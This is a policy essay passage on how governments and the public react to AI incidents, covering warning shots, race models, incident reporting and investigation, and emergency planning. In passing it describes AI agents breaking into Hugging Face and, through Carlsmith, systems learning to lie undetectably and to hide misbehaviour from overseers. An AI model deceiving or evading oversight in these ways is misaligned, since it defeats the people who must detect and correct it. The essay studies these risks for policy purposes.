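Even someone with no emotions would change their mind after an incident. The size of the change would depend on how long people had been observing the technology.

Suppose an observer wants to estimate how often a particular kind of serious AI incident happens. If one more occurs during the next year of observation, a standard statistical method adds one event and one year to the record:

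new rate = (past events + 1) / (past years + 1)

| Record before the new event | Old estimate per year | New estimate per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 10 years | 0.10 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 82% |
| 10 events in 100 years | 0.10 | 11/101 ≈ 0.109 | 9% |

If two observers start with the same risk estimate and see the same event, the one with ten years of experience should nearly double the estimate, while the one with a century of experience should barely change it. A large revision can therefore be right for a new technology, though an outsider might mistake it for panic. The same reasoning would explain why the talk at Harvard moved newcomers more than experts.

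The arithmetic also shows how much policy could reasonably change. If each incident costs $100 million, the expected loss rises from $10 million a year to about $18 million. On these figures, a government that was willing to spend up to the expected loss on prevention could now justify raising its annual limit to about $18 million, but not to $100 million.

An observer should also lower the estimate slowly. Two quiet years after the new event, the estimate for the newer technology is still 2/13, or 0.15, and it takes nine quiet years to return to 0.10. Public attention after a disaster often fades in months. By this standard, the sharp tightening after an incident may be more defensible than the later neglect.

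The method assumes that the underlying rate is constant and that the events are alike, and neither is quite true of AI. AI changes so quickly that experience with systems from five years ago may be a poor guide to today's, which is a reason to revise risk estimates more. But someone who already expected an incident, as some security experts did before the break-in at Hugging Face, has less reason to revise. A count can also rise just because more journalists are looking for incidents. And combining deaths linked to chatbots with break-ins by AI agents would produce a rate that describes neither.

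### Will warning shots help with AI?

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself catastrophic. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that one will persuade governments to act in time, and others think this hope is dangerous.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with AI agents that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. People will plausibly see small cases before large ones, because weaker agents are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. He thinks these small cases are important evidence and would rather they came early, to leave more time to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face closely matches his description.

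But he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots:

- Recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect.
- More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so incidents may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. People could conclude that someone had fixed the problem.
- Some companies or governments may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is smaller or want the profit and power. This puts pressure on more cautious rivals.

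Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were forming a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions continued. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. This significantly weakens the comparison, since slow, diffuse harm is much of what makes climate change hard to act on. The least certain of his three reasons is that systems will get better at hiding faster than people get better at detecting them. He notes that detection can improve.

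Some campaigners for a pause in AI development are more pessimistic, arguing that people may misunderstand an accident. If a medical AI system killed patients in several hospitals, the first reports might blame a power cut or a software update, and many people would have stopped following the story by the time investigators found the real cause. People could also take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. These campaigners conclude that warning shots help only if the public already understands the danger, so persuasion has to come first.

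They are right that cause and blame are often unclear early on. But people seem to need less preparation than this argument assumes. The experiments on algorithmic transference suggest that people generalise from one failed system to others without being taught to. The harder problem may be that the public draws a different lesson from the one campaigners want, since even after the break-in, more Americans worried about misuse than about rogue agents.

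The Iraq war suggests another danger, that a shock will empower people whose plans have little to do with it. Some members of George W. Bush's administration had called for removing Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, when few voters wanted this. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Americans fear worse ones, and advocates of war could present Iraq, which had no part in the attacks, as a possible source of weapons for terrorists. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. Similarly, an extremist's misuse of AI might strengthen officials who mainly want to beat China, or campaigners who mainly fear rogue systems. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 also frightened Americans, and their government accelerated the space race in response.

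The Iraq war analogy relies on a case that people remember because it ended badly. Walter Campbell of the FDA also used a disaster to promote a plan he already had, and the result was a good drug law. The invasion of Iraq came eighteen months after the September 11 attacks, so the decision was hardly made in the heat of the moment, and false intelligence contributed to it along with fear. In both cases, the shock mainly affected who got a hearing.

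### A race that disasters may not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft of which first appeared in 2025, argues that a warning shot would not slow competing developers even if it frightened all of them. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deploying costs *I* and wins a prize worth *V*. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both rivals suffer a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it. In the simplest version, the loser gets no share of the prize:

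value of deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

value of letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D

The loss from disaster, *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, leaving πV − I. Each rival therefore wants to deploy as soon as the prize, V, exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the cost (I) is 1, the chance of safety (π) is 0.8 and the loss (D) is 10. Each rival will race once the prize is worth 1.25, but the prize covers the full expected cost of deploying only above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 3.75. Between these two values, rivals deploy at an expected loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces both rivals that the loss would be 20, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to 6.25, so the region grows and neither rival slows down.

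Fear can even speed up the race if each rival trusts its own safety work more than the other's. If each puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and the other's at 0.75, the threshold for racing falls from 0.625 to zero when the loss rises from 10 to 20.

This is the most precise of the arguments against relying on warning shots, but its conclusion depends heavily on how Tan sets up the choice. Each rival compares deploying first with letting the other deploy now. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, and so neither risks the loss. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way. He also reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, modelled the decision before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. In their model, a warning shot that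 raised the expected harm could make restraint possible. The two models therefore differ mainly over whether rivals can still both choose to wait.

A disaster could also change π as well as *D*. If it convinced developers that safety was harder than they had thought and they halved π to 0.4, the threshold for racing would double to 2.5. That would delay a race for a modest prize but not one for a prize worth a hundred times the cost.

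Not every disaster falls equally on both rivals. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company about $20 billion directly. A private loss like that does not cancel out. Tan agrees that a warning shot could work if it led governments to impose liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system, or to make the winner share the prize. In the example, a private penalty of 5 for an unsafe deployment would raise the threshold for racing from 1.25 to 2.5. If he is right, anger that leads to fines and lawsuits might slow developers more than fear of catastrophe would, though nobody has tested this.

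After the break-in, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported a slowdown. Their support is consistent with the model, because rivals who would never slow down alone could all gain by slowing down together. Evidence that one of these companies had delayed a system while its competitors went ahead would count against the model.

### Doing too little, the wrong thing or too much

Governments can respond badly to a shock in three separate ways, and showing each one takes different evidence. Critics often call any of them "overreaction."

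| Failure | What the government does | Possible example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | Too little for the size of the risk | American drug law before 1937, which required no safety tests | A known, affordable measure would have prevented the harm |
| Misdirected reaction | Acts on something other than the cause | Invading Iraq after the attacks of 11 September | The rule or action doesn't address how the harm happened |
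| Overreaction | Acts on a real risk at excessive cost | Germany's closure of its reactors | Estimates of the costs and of the risk reduced |

The German example depends on Jarvis and colleagues having estimated the danger of an accident correctly. Sunstein's and Maor's arguments mostly concern overreaction. Those who say that only shocks get good rules adopted are worried about underreaction, and the Iraq analogy concerns misdirected reaction. People on different sides can therefore all be right about different laws, or even about the same one.

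Fear modestly raises risk estimates, so officials who follow them could overreact. Anger seems more likely to misdirect the response, since it focuses attention on whoever looks guilty. Underreaction is a particular danger when an algorithm causes the harm and nobody is obviously to blame. These links are inferred from studies of individuals, and no researcher appears to have studied how they affect the quality of laws.

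Doing nothing about the insurer's chatbot would be an underreaction, since the company could have prevented the harm by acting on the pharmacist's warnings. A law making chatbots identify themselves as machines would be misdirected, because the patients already knew they were talking to one. A ban on all medical chatbots might be an overreaction, depending on how many people they help and how often they are wrong. A government could pass both laws without requiring any company to act on its staff's warnings.

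## What could make responses to AI incidents steadier?

Governments could try two things to make responses to AI incidents less hasty and less easily forgotten. They could help officials and voters judge more carefully while angry or afraid, and settle some questions before an incident, when few people feel either emotion. Psychologists have tested the first approach, but mostly with emotions unrelated to the decision. Governments have tried the second in aviation, public health and counter-terrorism, but there is little evidence about how it affects fear or anger. Hardly any of these remedies have been tested in a real AI incident.

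### Having to justify a decision

Anger may affect people's decisions less if they expect to explain them. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock tested this in *Sober Second Thought* (1998) by showing some participants a video clip that made them angry and others a neutral one. Everyone then judged fictional cases in which someone had caused harm, in what seemed to be a separate study. Some participants were anonymous, while others expected to justify their judgments to an expert audience.

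Anger led people to consider fewer details of each case and to punish more harshly. Those who expected to justify themselves considered more details, and their anger had less effect on the punishments they chose. These effects held across four cases that differed in how deliberate and how severe the harm was. According to *Emotions and Decision Making*, a later review that Lerner co-wrote, participants who expected to justify themselves were just as angry as the others but relied on more relevant information.

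The experiment concerned incidental anger, so the closest parallel is an official who is still angry about one company's chatbot while ruling on another's. Nobody seems to have tested whether accountability improves judgments about the incident that caused the anger, or any judgments about AI.

Accountability can also backfire, depending on the audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views and have not yet taken a position will take the easy course and agree, while people who have already taken a position will mostly defend it. A minister who answers to an outraged parliament knows what it wants to hear. An auditor who will check the minister's reasoning a year later would probably be a better audience.

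More scrutiny also takes time. In a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock said that the checks and balances of American government should encourage more complex thinking, but that too many could cause "analysis paralysis".

Officials also cannot rely on discussion to calm them. In research on mock juries, discussion usually made outraged members more outraged, and groups awarded higher damages than their typical member had favoured beforehand.

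### Waiting, reinterpreting and getting the facts

The simplest remedy is to wait. *Emotions and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which anger changed people's choices immediately but not after a ten-minute delay, though Lerner and her co-authors suspect that such cases are rare. Most feelings fade, but each new report about an AI incident can revive them. Angry or frightened people also want to act at once, so few choose to wait. Rules can impose a delay, as some American states do for gun purchases.

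Trying to suppress an emotion usually fails. Reappraisal, which means deliberately thinking about the situation differently, works better. In one experiment, some Israelis received reappraisal training at around the time of a Palestinian bid for United Nations recognition. Both a week and five months later, they supported conciliatory policies more and aggressive ones less than an untrained group did. Governments can't train a whole population this way, but they could train the officials who would handle an AI emergency.

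Naming the source of an emotion sometimes reduces its effect on judgment. In a 1983 study, people's ratings of their own well-being depended on the weather until the researchers reminded them of the weather. But in another experiment, disgust made people get rid of their possessions even after a direct warning about this effect. The method also suits only incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the judgment. People angry at an insurer's chatbot already know why they are angry, and the reason is relevant to how dangerous the chatbot is.

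Telling people the base rate, meaning how often the harm usually occurs, may do little to reduce fear. In the electric shock experiment, exact odds made little difference to what people would pay. Information worked better in the experiments on algorithmic transference, where learning that algorithms differ mostly stopped people generalising from one failure. Information may help more when it answers the question people are asking, such as whether their own chatbot has the same fault. No study appears to have given people base rates after an AI incident, and for most AI harms nobody has a reliable rate to give.

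### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport and can't write rules or fine anyone. Its investigators look for the probable cause and recommend changes, and the law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from telling the truth, and the public gets an account of the event from people who have no company or policy to defend.

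The NTSB has already investigated at least one fatal AI failure. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators found that the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. They named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. An angry public looking for one culprit would probably not have spread the blame this way. But nobody measured whether the findings changed how people felt.

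No similar body covers chatbots or AI agents. The closest was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government set up in 2022 to examine major cyberattacks, but it has since closed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and later sued it. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but a company facing a lawsuit has good reason not to volunteer anything else.

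The main objection is delay. The NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash 20 months after it happened, and by then a policy window would normally have closed. The board partly avoids this by releasing preliminary facts within weeks of an accident.

A second objection is that angry people may want someone punished, and investigators who assign no blame can't provide punishment. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed students a film clip of a man beating a teenager, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of careless harm. Among students who thought the man had escaped punishment on a technicality, angrier students judged the unrelated cases more harshly, and anger accounted for 51% of the variation in harshness. The figure was 3% among students who thought he had been punished and 1% among those who had heard nothing about his fate.

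The groups were small (27 to 50 students), and an assault is not much like a software fault. Still, the result suggests that a slow investigation does less harm than a culprit visibly escaping punishment. In American aviation, the NTSB looks for causes while courts and regulators remain free to punish.

### Reporting incidents

Investigators can examine only the incidents they hear about, so in aviation NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems for the regulator. Similar reports about AI could also supply the missing base rates, which would help officials judge whether a shocking event was typical.

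California has gone furthest in the United States on incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and covered incident reporting, among other subjects. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its reporting rules passed without pressure from a crisis.

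The table compares the experts' principles with the law. It draws on three analyses of the bill, one by the California Legislature and two by committee staff of the California State Assembly.

| Principle in the experts' report | What became law |
|---|---|
| Require developers to report incidents and let users report voluntarily | Adopted. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Members of the public may also report. |
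| Start with a narrow set of events and revise it regularly | Partly adopted. The definition is narrow, and the Department of Technology must review new evidence every year, but it can only advise legislators to change the law. |
| Share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise | Partly adopted. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on. |
| Use existing legal powers to deal with the problems that reports reveal | Left open. The law does not say what officials must do about a report. |
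| Have independent assessors check developers' safety claims | Not adopted. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits. |

SB 53 did not apply in its first major test, the break-in at Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the law's definition of a critical incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody reported any injuries. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

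Bommasani and colleagues favoured a narrow start because reporting systems that accept everything can bury serious cases under trivial ones. But a near miss like the break-in can reveal a danger before anyone dies, so a definition that requires deaths or injuries excludes some of the most useful reports. Even compulsory systems miss many incidents, and the experts note that compliance has been low in vaccine reporting. These systems are also expensive to run. Estimates put the cost of the federal system for reporting cyberattacks in the billions of dollars over ten years.

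Reports can also feed alarm. The American system for reporting illnesses after vaccination accepts unverified reports from anyone, and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cited its raw totals as if the vaccines had caused every death listed. A growing count of AI incidents could mislead people in the same way, since it may mean only that more people are reporting.

California plans to publish one anonymised summary of AI incidents a year, starting in 2027. That should discourage panic about a single product, but CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the public won't learn which models pose a threat. A hospital choosing a triage program would want that information. The first summary has not appeared, so nobody knows whether it will calm or worry people.

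### Plans and draft laws written in advance

Officials who plan for an incident in advance have fewer decisions to make while frightened. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what to do when prevention fails. Other fields are better prepared. For example, international health rules require governments to report a possible global emergency within a fixed time, so they don't have to debate whether to report one.

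Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to imagined AI emergencies. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they didn't follow their plans. The insurer, for example, could have promised to switch off its chatbot's advice on medicines as soon as a pharmacist reported a dangerous answer.

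Nobody has built such a registry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to design a suitable emergency response plan among its open research questions. Mengesha acknowledges that badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms that would weaken trust in the system, and that companies prefer to keep their options open.

Draft laws prepared before a crisis have a longer record. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives two American examples besides the Patriot Act. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, based largely on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations an expert commission had published nine months before a major hack of government networks was discovered.

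The cyberattack law came from a public commission that weighed its proposals before the emergency, while the bank rescue began as a department's private draft. This matters because a prepared plan tends to favour whoever wrote it. Gabsherm wants campaigners for AI safety to prepare better and notes that the industry is well ahead of them, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing competing drafts before an emergency, so that opponents have time to find their faults.

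### Laws that expire or come up for review

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It should let a government act quickly after an incident and reconsider once people are calmer. The Patriot Act is a good test because Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Another provision expired in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice. Congress seems to have seriously reconsidered the expiring powers mainly when the public knew how officials were using them.

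Sunset clauses can also remove rules that some people think are worth keeping. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. An industry that dislikes a temporary rule may only have to wait for the public to lose interest. None of the laws passed after prominent AI incidents appears to have an expiry date, so sunset clauses are untested for AI.

A review clause is gentler because the law stays in force while officials check whether it still works. AI laws need such reviews because their details go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act relies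 partly on the same $100 million figure.

A review achieves little if nobody has to act on it. California's annual review produces recommendations that legislators can ignore. The EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews and lets regulators update many details, but Winter and Bullock note that its core definitions are fixed in the statute.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on being able to write good ones quickly. Governments would require companies to report on their most powerful models, protect whistleblowers, test models themselves and hire technical experts. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers instead of companies. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to share information, while the demand for action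 comes within days of an incident.

Events in 2026 give this some support. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. An agency with its own testers and legal powers designed for such incidents might have found a narrower measure. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models and gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but nobody has shown that it made Britain's response to any incident steadier.

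Critics could object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. This safeguard is weak after an incident, when the politicians may be the angriest people involved. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because they think the American government has already misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

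People who think the danger is close object instead that preparation is no substitute for limits. Barnett and Scher want an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. But they also favor preparing early, and want governments to build the means of stopping that development before there is political will to do so.

Even a well-prepared regulator might have missed the insurer's chatbot. The whistleblower protections that Winter and Bullock support are for employees of AI developers, but the pharmacist who twice warned the managers worked for a company that only used the technology.
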